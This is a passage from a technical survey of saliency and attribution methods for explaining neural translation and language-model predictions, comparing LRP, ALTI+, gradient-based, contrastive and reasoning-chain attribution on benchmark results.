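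In one example, their English–German system wrongly translated the noun "blooming" as a verb, and the norm flagged it. On a test set with mistranslations labelled by GPT-4o, the norm had an F1 of 0.19. Projecting the output words' probabilities back to the source scored 0.12 with a statistical aligner and 0.10 with attention. An F1 of 0.19 is still weak, and they did not try gradient × input. But if the norm is high where the model is unsure, ranking words by norm mixes those that determined the prediction with those the model handled badly.

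### How much comes from the source and how much from the prefix?

The fidelity test always picks the same number of words from the source and the prefix, and the student test uses only the source, so neither measures how much a prediction depends on the source and how much on the prefix. LRP is a natural tool for this because of its conservation property, which means the scores sum to the output and can be read as shares of it.

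Yanzhuo Ding and colleagues applied LRP to recurrent translation models in 2017, mainly to visualise them. Shuoyang Ding, Xu and Koehn later doubted whether the method was mathematically sound for models with attention. Voita and colleagues then extended it to the Transformer. They start with a relevance of 1 at the model's top-scoring word and pass it down through the decoder. At each decoder layer, some of the relevance leaks into the encoder through cross-attention, and they trace that part back to the source words. For every prediction,

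$$R(\text{source}) + R(\text{prefix}) = 1.$$

They averaged the shares over 1,000 English–French sentence pairs of equal length. The source's share fell as the translation grew longer, and it dropped sharply when the model predicted whether the sentence should end. When they replaced the translation prefix with the start of an unrelated sentence, the source's share fell substantially at every position, even when the prefix was only one word long. The model used the source more when it continued its own translation than when it continued a human one, perhaps because its own translations are simpler.

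One comparison by Voita and colleagues offers some independent support for LRP. In ordinary training, a translation model is always given correct prefixes, so it may learn to rely on them too much. Minimum risk training avoids this by training the model on its own translations, and Wang and Sennrich had already found that it reduces hallucinations. When the prefix was unrelated to the source, the model trained this way had the highest source share, which is consistent with Wang and Sennrich's finding.

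Voita and colleagues pass down only positive relevance, because heat maps that included negative relevance did not look reasonable to them. Sixt and colleagues showed that such rules can make image explanations almost independent of the output being explained. Voita and colleagues did not test whether this also happens in their translation models. If it does, the source share may still measure how much information comes from the source in general, but we could learn little from it about why the model chose one word over another.

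Voita and colleagues' results also appear to conflict with those of Ferrando and Costa-jussà. In the LRP scores, the end-of-sentence token influences translations more than any other source token, while Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that its value vector was close to zero. This may be because the two studies used different models and languages, or because Voita and colleagues divided each source token's score by the source's total share before comparing tokens. If the model hardly uses the source for some word, the end-of-sentence token could receive most of a very small share and still look important.

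ALTI+, the method Ferrando and colleagues used to study hallucinations, gives source and prefix shares for a single prediction without using gradients. It treats the output $y$ of an attention block as a sum of vectors $v_j$, one for each input, with the attention weights and the normalising factor fixed at their actual values. An input gets a larger share if its vector is closer to the output:

$$c_j = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - v_j\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - v_k\|_1\big)}.$$

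Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Suppose the output is (3, 1), and two words contribute (2, 1) and (1, 0). Their distances from the output are 1 and 3. Subtracting these from the output's own length, 4, gives the words scores of 3 and 1, which become 75% and 25% after the division. In the decoder's cross-attention, one of the vectors comes from the skip connection and contains information from the prefix. Multiplying the shares through all the layers gives a score for every source and prefix word.

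Like the LRP rule, this method never gives a word a negative score. It also leaves out the decoder's feedforward layers and stops at the decoder's final vector, before the model computes the logits. It would therefore give "Llegó" and "la" identical explanations at the start of the same translation, a problem Ding and colleagues also found with attention. This matters less for detecting hallucinations, a task for which Dale and colleagues later used ALTI+, because the main question is whether the model used the source at all.

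## Do saliency scores explain next-word predictions?

Researchers use grammar to check explanations of next-word predictions, because a model that continues a text has no source sentence and therefore no word alignments to check against. If a model continues "The flights the airline was canceling" with "were", the plural "flights" should count in favour of that choice and the singular "airline" against it. A parser can find a verb's subject automatically, so researchers can test thousands of sentences without annotating them by hand.

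### Cues and attractors

Poerner and colleagues introduced this kind of test. Besides the subject test described earlier, they used a looser one, which only required the highest-scoring word to be a noun with the grammatical number the network predicted. This test can also be used when the network predicts the wrong number for the verb. On their LSTM, LRP's highest-scoring word passed in 52% of those cases, compared with 46% for gradient × input, 19% for the gradient norm and 12% for a random word. But their networks had only 50 hidden units and predicted "singular" or "plural", not words.

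Ding and Koehn brought the test to full-size language models. They divide the nouns before the verb into cues, which have the same number as the correct verb, and attractors, which have the other number. If the model chooses the correct number, an explanation passes when

$$\max_{w \in C} \psi(w) > \max_{w \in A} \psi(w),$$

where $\psi(w)$ is the score of word $w$, $C$ is the set of cues and $A$ the set of attractors. If the model chooses the wrong number, the highest-scoring attractor has to beat the highest-scoring cue. Random scores pass about half the time.

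However, a model has to get more than the verb's number right. After "At the polling station people", a model might predict "vote". "People" explains why the verb is plural, but "polling station" explains why it is "vote" and not "sing". An explanation that gave "station" the highest score could be good and still fail the test.

Ding and Koehn therefore replaced each model's final layer with a probe, a new layer that predicts only a tag such as "singular" or "plural". They trained only the probe. The gradients then start from the probe's choice between singular and plural, so the saliency scores should mostly exclude evidence for "vote" over "sing".

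### Three architectures on four datasets

The models were an LSTM with 162 million parameters, a quasi-recurrent network (QRNN) with 154 million and a Transformer with 247 million, all trained on Wikipedia text. Ding and Koehn tested them on four datasets:

- **Newspaper sentences.** These are 1,448 cases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed text. Each has at least one attractor, and the verb never comes directly after its subject.
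- **Constructed number sentences.** These are 6,280 sentence openings such as "the consultant that loves the parents", with one cue and one attractor each.
- **Long documents.** In 586 passages, usually of several hundred words, the model has to choose a masculine or feminine pronoun. The nearest person mentioned always has the wrong gender.
- **Constructed gender sentences.** These are 1,000 openings such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because", where either pronoun could follow. Ding and Koehn arbitrarily treat the feminine one as expected.

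All the scores use gradient × input, on its own, with SmoothGrad (30 noisy copies), or with Integrated Gradients (100 steps). The table shows the percentage of cases that passed.

| Model and method | Newspaper | Constructed number | Long documents | Constructed gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain | 45.2 | 30.4 | 28.8 | 40.3 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 95.0 | 79.9 | 98.4 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 81.6 | 88.8 | 58.5 | 88.1 |
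| QRNN, plain | 46.3 | 51.1 | 66.9 | 24.2 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 57.5 | 70.7 | 50.3 | 79.0 |
| QRNN, Integrated Gradients | 69.7 | 79.7 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Transformer, plain | 55.1 | 72.3 | 67.4 | 78.1 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 84.2 | 89.5 | 95.6 | 99.4 |
| Transformer, Integrated Gradients | 73.4 | 84.9 | 82.9 | 80.6 |

On newspaper sentences, the plain scores were close to useless for all three models. SmoothGrad was the best method for the Transformer on every dataset, while Integrated Gradients did better on the LSTM's newspaper sentences and on three of the QRNN's four datasets. So there is no single best method, even for one test. (One figure must be a misprint. The QRNN's 66.9% for plain scores on long documents is higher than both of the rates it averages, 63.8% for correct predictions and 54.6% for wrong ones.)

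Some plain scores did much worse than chance. The LSTM's pass rate was 30.4% on the number sentences, and the QRNN's was 24.2% on the gender sentences. Each constructed sentence has only one cue and one attractor, so flipping the sign of every score would turn each failure into a pass and raise these rates to 69.6% and 75.8%. Random errors in the gradient would produce a pass rate of about 50%, so they can't be the whole problem.

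One possible cause, which nobody seems to have checked, is that the output rises for most of the way from the zero vector to the real embedding and then dips slightly near the end. The gradient at the real embedding would then have the wrong sign, while Integrated Gradients and averaging the gradient over a wide enough region would usually give the right one.

The architectures differ most clearly on the long documents. With the best method for each, the Transformer passed 95.6% of the time, the LSTM 79.9% and the QRNN 73.7%, although all three chose the right pronoun between 71% and 76% of the time. Ding and Koehn suspect that the gradient shrinks as it passes back through the recurrent networks, which is the vanishing saliency described earlier.

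Splitting the results by whether the model was right supports this. The nearest person always has the wrong gender, so a method that favours recent words should do badly when the model is right and well when it is wrong. SmoothGrad passed 43.6% of the time on the QRNN when the model was right and 66.9% when it was wrong. On the LSTM, the rates were 76.7% and 88.0%. On the Transformer, they were almost equal, at 95.1% and 97.1%. However, a recurrent model may also make more of its mistakes because it really does rely on the nearest person, and then a high pass rate on those mistakes would be correct.

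On newspaper sentences, explanations were usually worse when the model was wrong, which makes saliency less useful for finding out why a model made a mistake. For example, Integrated Gradients on the LSTM passed 85.6% of the time for correct predictions and 57.1% for incorrect ones.

### Sensible scores and consistent scores

Ding and Koehn also tested whether explanations stay the same when the model's reasoning presumably does. In one test, they replaced nouns with others of the same number or gender. For example, "The nun bought the son a gift because" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because" should get similar scores for a feminine pronoun. In the other, they trained a smaller model to imitate each original (distillation) and compared the two models' explanations of the same text. The table shows the average correlation between the two sets of scores for explanations of the expected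 tag.

| Model and method | Nouns replaced: number | Nouns replaced: gender | Distilled copy: newspaper | Distilled copy: long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain | 0.532 | 0.447 | 0.325 | 0.301 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.481 | 0.560 | 0.242 | 0.190 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.548 | 0.256 |
| QRNN, plain | 0.226 | 0.566 | 0.208 | 0.147 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.166 | 0.184 | 0.043 | 0.010 |
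| QRNN, Integrated Gradients | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.259 | 0.305 |
| Transformer, plain | 0.367 | 0.545 | 0.160 | 0.289 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.604 | 0.775 | 0.584 | 0.688 |
| Transformer, Integrated Gradients | 0.521 | 0.542 | 0.239 | 0.219 |

SmoothGrad on the Transformer did best in both kinds of test, but elsewhere a method that did better in one could do worse in the other. On the constructed number sentences, SmoothGrad on the LSTM passed the agreement test 95.0% of the time, compared with 30% for the plain scores, but was slightly less consistent when the nouns changed, with a correlation of 0.481 compared with 0.532. The contrast was larger for the QRNN on the gender sentences, where SmoothGrad raised the pass rate from 24.2% to 79.0% but lowered the correlation from 0.566 to 0.184.

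This can happen because the agreement test uses only the scores for cues and attractors, while the correlation includes every word. A method can rank "nun" above "son" each time yet give "bought" and "gift" very different scores from one sentence to the next. But a method that always gave the last word the top score would be very consistent and useless for understanding the model. Ding and Koehn conclude that people should trust an explanation only if the method does well on both tests.

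The QRNN and its distilled copy had the worst result in the benchmark. The correlation between SmoothGrad's scores for the two networks was 0.043 on newspaper sentences and 0.010 on long documents, so one network's scores are practically no help in predicting the other's.

The QRNN's explanations probably don't differ from its copy's merely because the copy reaches the same predictions in a different way. The copy had three layers instead of four, and its perplexity was only slightly worse, at 36.5 compared with 32.1. The Transformer's copy had 4 layers instead of 16 and lost more accuracy as a language model, yet SmoothGrad's correlation there was 0.584. It would be strange if removing one layer had completely changed how the QRNN computes its predictions when the Transformer's method mostly survived the loss of 12.

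Removing that one layer also made the QRNN much easier to explain. With Integrated Gradients, the pass rate rose from 79.7% to 98.1% on the constructed number sentences and from 76.8% to 97.4% on the gender sentences. Consistency under noun replacement rose from 0.448 to 0.733 on the number sentences. Whether Integrated Gradients seems reliable or seriously doubtful for QRNNs therefore depends on which of the two networks is tested.

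Ding and Koehn tested how a Transformer's size affects saliency methods by training models with 2 to 8 layers and different numbers of attention heads, embedding sizes and feedforward widths. On newspaper sentences, Integrated Gradients worked better for deeper models and SmoothGrad for shallower ones. On long documents, SmoothGrad did about equally well at every size. They found no clear pattern for the other settings, and recommend testing a saliency method on the exact model it will be used to explain.

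### "Were" instead of what?

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* that a trained probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model does. A model's final vector could contain information about grammatical number that the output layer ignores, and a probe trained to find number would use it anyway. The explanation would then describe the model's prediction badly, even though it described the probe's correctly.

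Contrastive explanation avoids this by keeping the model's own output layer and changing the question. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, ask why a model predicted one word instead of another, which they call the foil. If $y$ is the predicted word and $z$ the foil, the gradient becomes

$$g_i^* = \frac{\partial (\ell_y - \ell_z)}{\partial e_i},$$

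where $\ell_y$ and $\ell_z$ are the two logits and $e_i$ is the embedding of word $i$. One can take the norm of $g_i^*$ or its dot product with $e_i$, as before. With the dot product, the contrastive score is simply the score for $y$ minus the score for $z$.

A toy example shows what the subtraction does. Suppose three words contribute to the logits of "were" and "was" as follows:

| Word | "were" | "was" | "were" instead of "was" |
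|---|---|---|---|
| "flights" | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| "airline" | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| "canceling" | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If we explain the logit of "were", "canceling" looks three times as important as "flights" because it signals that a verb comes next. But it supports "was" just as strongly, so it doesn't affect the choice between the two verbs.

Explaining one logit alone can also mislead, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. An input word that did only this would not affect the prediction, yet an explanation of a single logit would assign it importance. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids this, because the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two words' probabilities.

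Different foils can give different explanations of the same prediction. When GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", ordinary gradient × input assigned most of the saliency to "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing". The word "dog" stood out when the foil was "crying", and "stop" stood out when it was "walking". These explanations are compatible because they answer different questions.

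In translation, too, the explanation changes when the question compares two words. A model translating English into French rendered "it", referring to a vase, as the masculine "il". In the ordinary explanation, the English word "vase" contributed to "il". When Yin and Neubig asked why the model had chosen "il" instead of the feminine "elle", the words "nouveau vase" in the French prefix, which show the gender, contributed too.

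Yin and Neubig measured the benefit using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. They checked how highly each method ranked the word that determines which sentence is grammatical. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank for GPT-2, which is 1 if that word always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

| Deciding word | Random | Gradient × input | Contrastive gradient × input |
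|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, with another noun in between ("A sketch of lights doesn't") | 0.494 | 0.369 | 0.631 |
| Subject, usually next to the verb ("Jeffrey hasn't") | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.889 |
| "This" or "these", next to its noun ("this mouse") | 0.437 | 0.984 | 0.507 |

The contrast helped a lot when another noun came between the deciding word and the prediction, but hurt when the deciding word came directly before the prediction. Ordinary gradient × input tends to highlight the previous word whatever the question is, so it scores very well when that word happens to be the answer. Its 0.984 in the last row is therefore not good evidence for the method. But the contrastive score of 0.507 is still poor, because it is only a little better than random.

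Yin and Neubig also tested whether the explanations help people. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had ranked higher, in 4,000 cases altogether. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient × input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. When GPT-2 had ranked the wrong word higher, they were right only 52.3% of the time even with the contrastive version, barely better than guessing. The explanations helped a little, but the students seem to have relied mostly on their own sense of which word was correct.

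### Agreement in GPT-2 and Llama 3

Arras and colleagues applied the contrastive approach to about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia, each with at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and its verb. For every correct prediction, they explained the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form. They needed no probe because the two forms differ only in number.

Their criterion is stricter than Ding and Koehn's because only the grammatical subject counts as correct. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

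| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient × input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| LRP, constant attention | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
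| Random | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

The random figure is lower for BERT because BERT also reads the text after the verb, so there are more tokens to choose from.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, which, like the related method for translation, needs no gradients and treats the attention weights as fixed. But ALTI-Logit starts from the logit, so it can explain why a model predicted one word instead of another. It splits the logit into contributions from each layer, then traces the attention layers' contributions, but not the feedforward layers', back to the input words.

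Plain gradient × input was no better than random on GPT-2 small and not much better on Llama. Explaining the right quantity is therefore not enough if the backward pass distorts the scores. The gradient norm tied for first place on BERT base but was almost random on Llama, so a good result on one Transformer is weak evidence that a method will work on another. Repairing the backward pass helped on every model, but the best repair differed between model families.

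This benchmark leaves out SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients because both have settings that can't be tuned without knowing the right answer. That objection is reasonable, but as a result SmoothGrad, the best method in Ding and Koehn's benchmark, has not been compared with the best methods in this one. SmoothGrad did badly in the deletion tests on Llama 2 described earlier, so its success on a 2021 Transformer may not carry over.

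Scores on such a benchmark depend heavily on how it is built. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* had used a similar test, but its answer key always marked the first subject in the sentence as correct, and in longer sentences that subject often belongs to a different verb. Correcting the key raised ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81, a difference as large as many of those between methods.

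Arras and colleagues also tried a measure that counts a token as correctly classified if it is in the subject and has a positive score, or is outside the subject and has a score of zero or below. Gradient × input did best for every model, with 0.50 to 0.61, compared with 0.50 for random scores. Every other method did worse than random. The measure penalises a method for giving any word outside the subject a positive score, however small, and Arras and colleagues reject its assumption that only the subject should count in favour of the verb.

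The same assumption affects the other measures less. On GPT-2 and Llama, even the best methods assigned only about 40% of the positive relevance to the subject. The rest could be noise, or the models could be using other words.

### Does the model use the subject?

Agreement tests assume that a model that predicts the correct verb form has used the subject, or at least a noun of the right number. One way to check this without an attribution method is to change the subject and see whether the prediction changes.

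Finlayson and colleagues switched the subject between singular and plural ("author" to "authors") and measured the effect on the ratio of the two verb forms' probabilities. When the subject stood directly before the verb, the switch shifted the ratio towards the other form by a factor of roughly 1,000 to 5,000 on average, depending on the size of GPT-2. The switch had almost no effect in models with random weights. The subject therefore strongly affects which verb form trained GPT-2 models predict, at least in the study's short, artificial sentences.

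The effect was smaller when a phrase containing another noun separated the subject from the verb, as in "The mother behind the cars approves". The benchmarks use sentences of this kind. Finlayson and colleagues' figures are also averages of ratios, which a few very confident predictions can dominate, so a large average doesn't guarantee that the subject determined the prediction in every case.

The subject of a singular verb may also get a low score for another reason. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) studied an LSTM with a method that splits each internal state into a part that comes from a chosen phrase and a part that doesn't. The LSTM's predictions of plural verbs depended strongly on the subject, but its predictions of singular verbs did not. It seemed to have a singular default stored in its weights, which it used unless something in the sentence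 called for a plural.

If that is right, a faithful explanation of a singular verb should give little credit to any word, and it will fail a benchmark that requires the subject to rank highest. Jumelet and colleagues' evidence also comes from an attribution method, so it could share some of the same faults. The default may also differ between models. Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 was always more confident about agreement with plural subjects, and suggested that its default might be the plural. About a third of the verbs in Arras and colleagues' dataset are singular, so separate results for singular and plural verbs would be informative.

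Words other than nouns can also indicate whether the verb will be singular or plural. In Poerner and colleagues' example, "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good clue that the verb will be plural. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that language models may rely on specific patterns or surface cues instead of a general rule of agreement.

In Ding and Koehn's earlier example, all three methods ranked "recovery" above the subject, "fact". These explanations pass Ding and Koehn's own test because both nouns are singular. Ranking "recovery" above "fact" would count against them under Arras and colleagues' stricter rule, but neither test can determine whether the model used "recovery".

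A better benchmark could combine the two approaches. For each sentence, researchers would switch each noun, including the subject, between singular and plural, one at a time, and record which switches changed the model's preference. They would then check whether the saliency scores identified those nouns. The correct answers would come from the model's behaviour instead of English grammar, though some of the altered sentences would be ungrammatical.

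### Explaining real mistakes

Subject-verb agreement is a convenient case because the alternative to "were" is obviously "was". When a model makes a mistake in ordinary use, someone has to decide which word was wrong and what it should have been.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried contrastive attribution on 926 failures by small Qwen3 models in instruction following, tool use, mathematics and programming. Four language models proposed the first token at which each answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals on which at least two agreed. The team then looked for a replacement token that would lead to a correct answer. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the replacement's by more than 1. Only about a fifth of the failures met all the conditions.

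For these cases they used AttnLRP to explain the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of the replacement. In one example, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but its score showed no such effect. In a larger model from the same family, the word had a clearly negative score.

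Tan and colleagues judged that the scores revealed what had gone wrong in most of the usable cases outside mathematics, usually that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. This is a judgement of plausibility, since people decided from heat maps whether the scores made sense of the error. Masking the highest-scoring tokens gave stronger evidence, because masking about two on average was enough to make the model stop predicting the wrong token.

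Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one, the model had to continue "$(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$" and ranked the digit 0 above the correct digit 1. The input contained all the necessary information, and the mistake lay in the calculation. Tan and colleagues think explaining it may require tracing the calculation through individual neurons, because scores for the input words can't show where the arithmetic went wrong.

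## What changes when the model writes a long answer?

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it gives its answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the prompt affects the end of the answer partly through the words in between, and a map for one predicted word can miss that influence. Suppose the prompt is "A shop has 3 boxes of 4 pens. It sells 5 pens. How many are left?" and the model writes:

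1. 3 × 4 = 12.
2. 12 − 5 = 7.
3. The answer is 7.

The model only has to copy the last "7" from step 2, so an attribution for that word can correctly give nearly all the credit to step 2 and almost none to the prompt. Yet the answer still depends on the prompt, because if the shop had 2 boxes, the model would have written 8, then 3, and answered 3.

The gradient misses this because it is computed with the words already written held fixed. It measures the effect of a slight change to the embedding of "3" while "12" and the first "7" stay the same. Deletion scores have the same problem. If we blank out "3 boxes" but leave the steps in place, the model will probably still answer 7. Some of the prompt's influence reaches the gradient, because the hidden states at "12" contain information from the prompt. But the choice of "12" over "8" is a discrete step, and no gradient flows through it.

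*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied AttnLRP to Qwen3 8B on a task that required finding several facts scattered through a long text. The model's own reasoning received about 80% of the attribution, rising to over 90% as the reasoning got longer. When the model answered directly, 26% of the prompt tokens known to matter ranked in the top tenth of prompt tokens, but when it reasoned first, fewer than 10% did. This ranking excluded the model's own words, so the order of the prompt tokens itself got worse. AttnLRP may not be at fault, because if the model copies its answer from its reasoning, the prompt's direct effect is small and the prompt tokens' scores may be mostly noise.

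### Chaining the maps together

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow the influence back through the intermediate text. Their method, CAGE, works on sentences:

1. Apply an ordinary attribution method to everything the model wrote, scoring both the prompt and the model's earlier words.
2. Average the token scores into one score for each pair of sentences.
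3. Set negative scores to zero, and rescale the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to 1.
4. Multiply the scores along every path from the answer back to the prompt, and add up the paths.

If $A_{ij}$ is the share of sentence $i$'s credit that goes to sentence $j$, the total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The first term is direct influence, the second is influence through one sentence in between, and so on. The series ends because a sentence can only influence later sentences.

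For the pens, the direct shares might look like this:

| Explained sentence | "3 boxes of 4 pens" | "sells 5 pens" | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Step 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |
| Step 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Attributing step 3 directly gives the prompt a score of 0. Following the paths gives "sells 5 pens" a score of 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 and "3 boxes of 4 pens" a score of 1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

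Walker and Ewetz applied CAGE to five base methods. Two use gradients: Integrated Gradients with 20 steps, and those scores multiplied by attention weights. The other three change the input. One blanks out a sentence and records the change in probability, context length probing measures the change in the whole distribution over next words, and ReAGent substitutes words that another language model suggests. Walker and Ewetz then removed prompt sentences, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the probability of the original output. For maths questions, the table shows the area under the resulting probability curve, where lower is better, first with direct attribution and then with CAGE.

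| Base method | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.257 → 0.229 | 0.429 → 0.412 | 0.310 → 0.297 | 0.204 → 0.196 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.268 → 0.239 | 0.429 → 0.409 | 0.315 → 0.302 | 0.223 → 0.218 |
| Context length probing | 0.233 → 0.208 | 0.238 → 0.222 | 0.224 → 0.198 | 0.161 → 0.158 |
| ReAGent | 0.283 → 0.204 | 0.277 → 0.218 | 0.248 → 0.186 | 0.202 → 0.149 |
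| Sentence deletion | 0.289 → 0.213 | 0.285 → 0.221 | 0.238 → 0.184 | 0.195 → 0.154 |

CAGE improved the average score in all 120 comparisons, which covered three datasets and two versions of the deletion test. The average gains were between 11% and 16%. (The 40% in the paper's abstract comes from a different measure, of how evenly the scores cover the sentences needed to solve a maths problem.)

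CAGE's gains were much smaller for gradients than for sentence deletion, since a chain of maps can't be much better than the maps in it. On the maths questions, CAGE improved Integrated Gradients by 4–11% and sentence deletion by 21–26%. On Llama 3 8B, Integrated Gradients with CAGE was still far worse than sentence deletion without it. Walker and Ewetz also tried 100 multi-step questions on Qwen 3 14B, the largest model in the study. CAGE improved the score for attention × Integrated Gradients only from 0.335 to 0.332 (lower is better), but improved the score for sentence deletion from 0.179 to 0.139.

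The rescaling is also a strong assumption. Every generated sentence passes on exactly one unit of credit, even "Let me work through this", which the model might write after any maths question. Because CAGE discards negative scores, it can't show that part of the prompt counted against the answer. When Walker and Ewetz dropped both rules, some totals became enormous and others flipped sign from step to step. They describe the graph as an abstraction, not an account of the model's internal computation.

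Finding the right source is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because a method can find it without describing what the model did. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence back turn by turn through conversations in which a model acts as an agent. On two datasets, this raised the share of correct sources found from 58.5% to 80.7% and from 39.8% to 76.5%, with a scorer that only compares the meanings of texts, without using the model's internals.

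### The cost of one map per word

A single backward pass takes little time. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed one at 0.027 seconds on a small Llama model, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. It was this fast because they computed gradients only for the input embeddings, not the model's weights.

Long answers take more computation to explain because each token needs its own saliency map. With 20 steps per token, Integrated Gradients needs 100,000 backward passes for a 5,000-token answer. Pan and colleagues put the time at over 10 hours. Memory is also a problem because an ordinary backward pass needs every layer's intermediate results for the whole text. In their tests, Integrated Gradients ran out of memory on longer texts, even on a machine with 400 GB.

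If we only want one map for the whole answer, we need only one backward pass. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a backward pass from the total log-probability gives the sum of the gradient × input scores for all the words in the answer. This shortcut doesn't work for the gradient norm, because gradients for different words can cancel before we take the norm.

A single saliency map for the whole answer also covers part of the indirect influence. In the pens example, "3 boxes of 4 pens" gets credit for making "12" likely, because "12" is one of the words to explain. But the map can't show how much of that credit relates to the final answer. If the model wrote a long digression about pens, the words that prompted it would get credit too.

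Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, doesn't use gradients. It uses the same measure of closeness between vectors as ALTI+, but applies it to a whole span of text at once. It first explains the answer, then explains the reasoning tokens that scored highest, and adds the results. For a 5,000-token span, this took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest method that explains one token at a time. In their main experiments, FlashTrace goes back through the reasoning only once. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, argues that such a short trace still gives too much credit to the reasoning and too little to the image.

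### Replacing the gradient with a measured difference

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, keep the single backward pass but change what it passes back. They run the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the real prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by the end-of-sequence token. At every operation they then use the slope between the two runs:

$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0},$$

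where $a$ is an input to the operation, $h$ is its output, and the subscripts mark the real run (1) and the masked run (0). For a tanh whose input is 3 in the real run and 0 in the masked one, this slope is 0.33, while the gradient at 3 is only 0.01. Saturation therefore no longer hides the word. For attention, they average the weights and values of the two runs, and they use a similar two-run slope for the softmax, where You and colleagues had blamed the local slope for AttnLRP's errors. The scores have signs, and they add up to the measured change in the response's log-probability.

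The table shows Liang and colleagues' deletion results for Qwen3 8B on the examples that Pan and colleagues released. Lower scores are better.

| Task | Deletion | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| Multi-step questions (MoreHopQA) | 0.249 | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| Following variable assignments, two steps | 0.384 | 0.319 | 0.132 | 0.100 |
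| Retrieving eight facts | 0.499 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |

DeltaTrace did best on 10 of 13 tasks, but the test favors it. The test removes tokens by replacing them with the end-of-sequence token, which DeltaTrace also uses to represent a missing word. DeltaTrace and FlashTrace took about the same total time on 16 examples (11.4 and 12.2 seconds).

AttnLRP explained single next-word predictions well, but it did worse than deletion on MoreHopQA. Its results depend heavily on the set-up. On the two-step variable task, Pan and colleagues found only 21% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth of AttnLRP's ranking. Liang and colleagues found 83% with the same model and task, but they explained only the answer tokens and ranked only the passage tokens. FlashTrace scored about 70% in both papers. Perhaps tokens outside the passage, such as instructions, ranked highest in Pan and colleagues' test,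 which would have made AttnLRP's scores for the passage look much worse than they were.

### Tokens that draw attention whatever they say

The weights of an attention head must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on the first tokens of the text, which researchers call attention sinks. The final punctuation marks in the translation models described earlier played a similar role.

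Attention sinks can also raise gradient scores. Liu and colleagues found raised scores on the earliest tokens when a Llama model continued a random walk of numbers, and they attribute this to sinks. These scores may accurately measure sensitivity, since changing the first token can redirect attention throughout the text, but they don't mean that the model used the token's content.

Chaining maps could make this worse. Suppose each word's map assigns 20% of the credit to the first token and the rest to the previous word. After five steps back, the first token has $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, of the credit. Averaging over sentences, as CAGE does, reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

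### Averaging over the words that could have been there

Instead of blanking out a word, which can produce unnatural text, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token that could have stood in the same place. The score of prompt token $p_\mu$ for a response $r$ is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{v} P(r \mid p_{\mu \to v})\, P(v \mid \text{rest of the prompt})},$$

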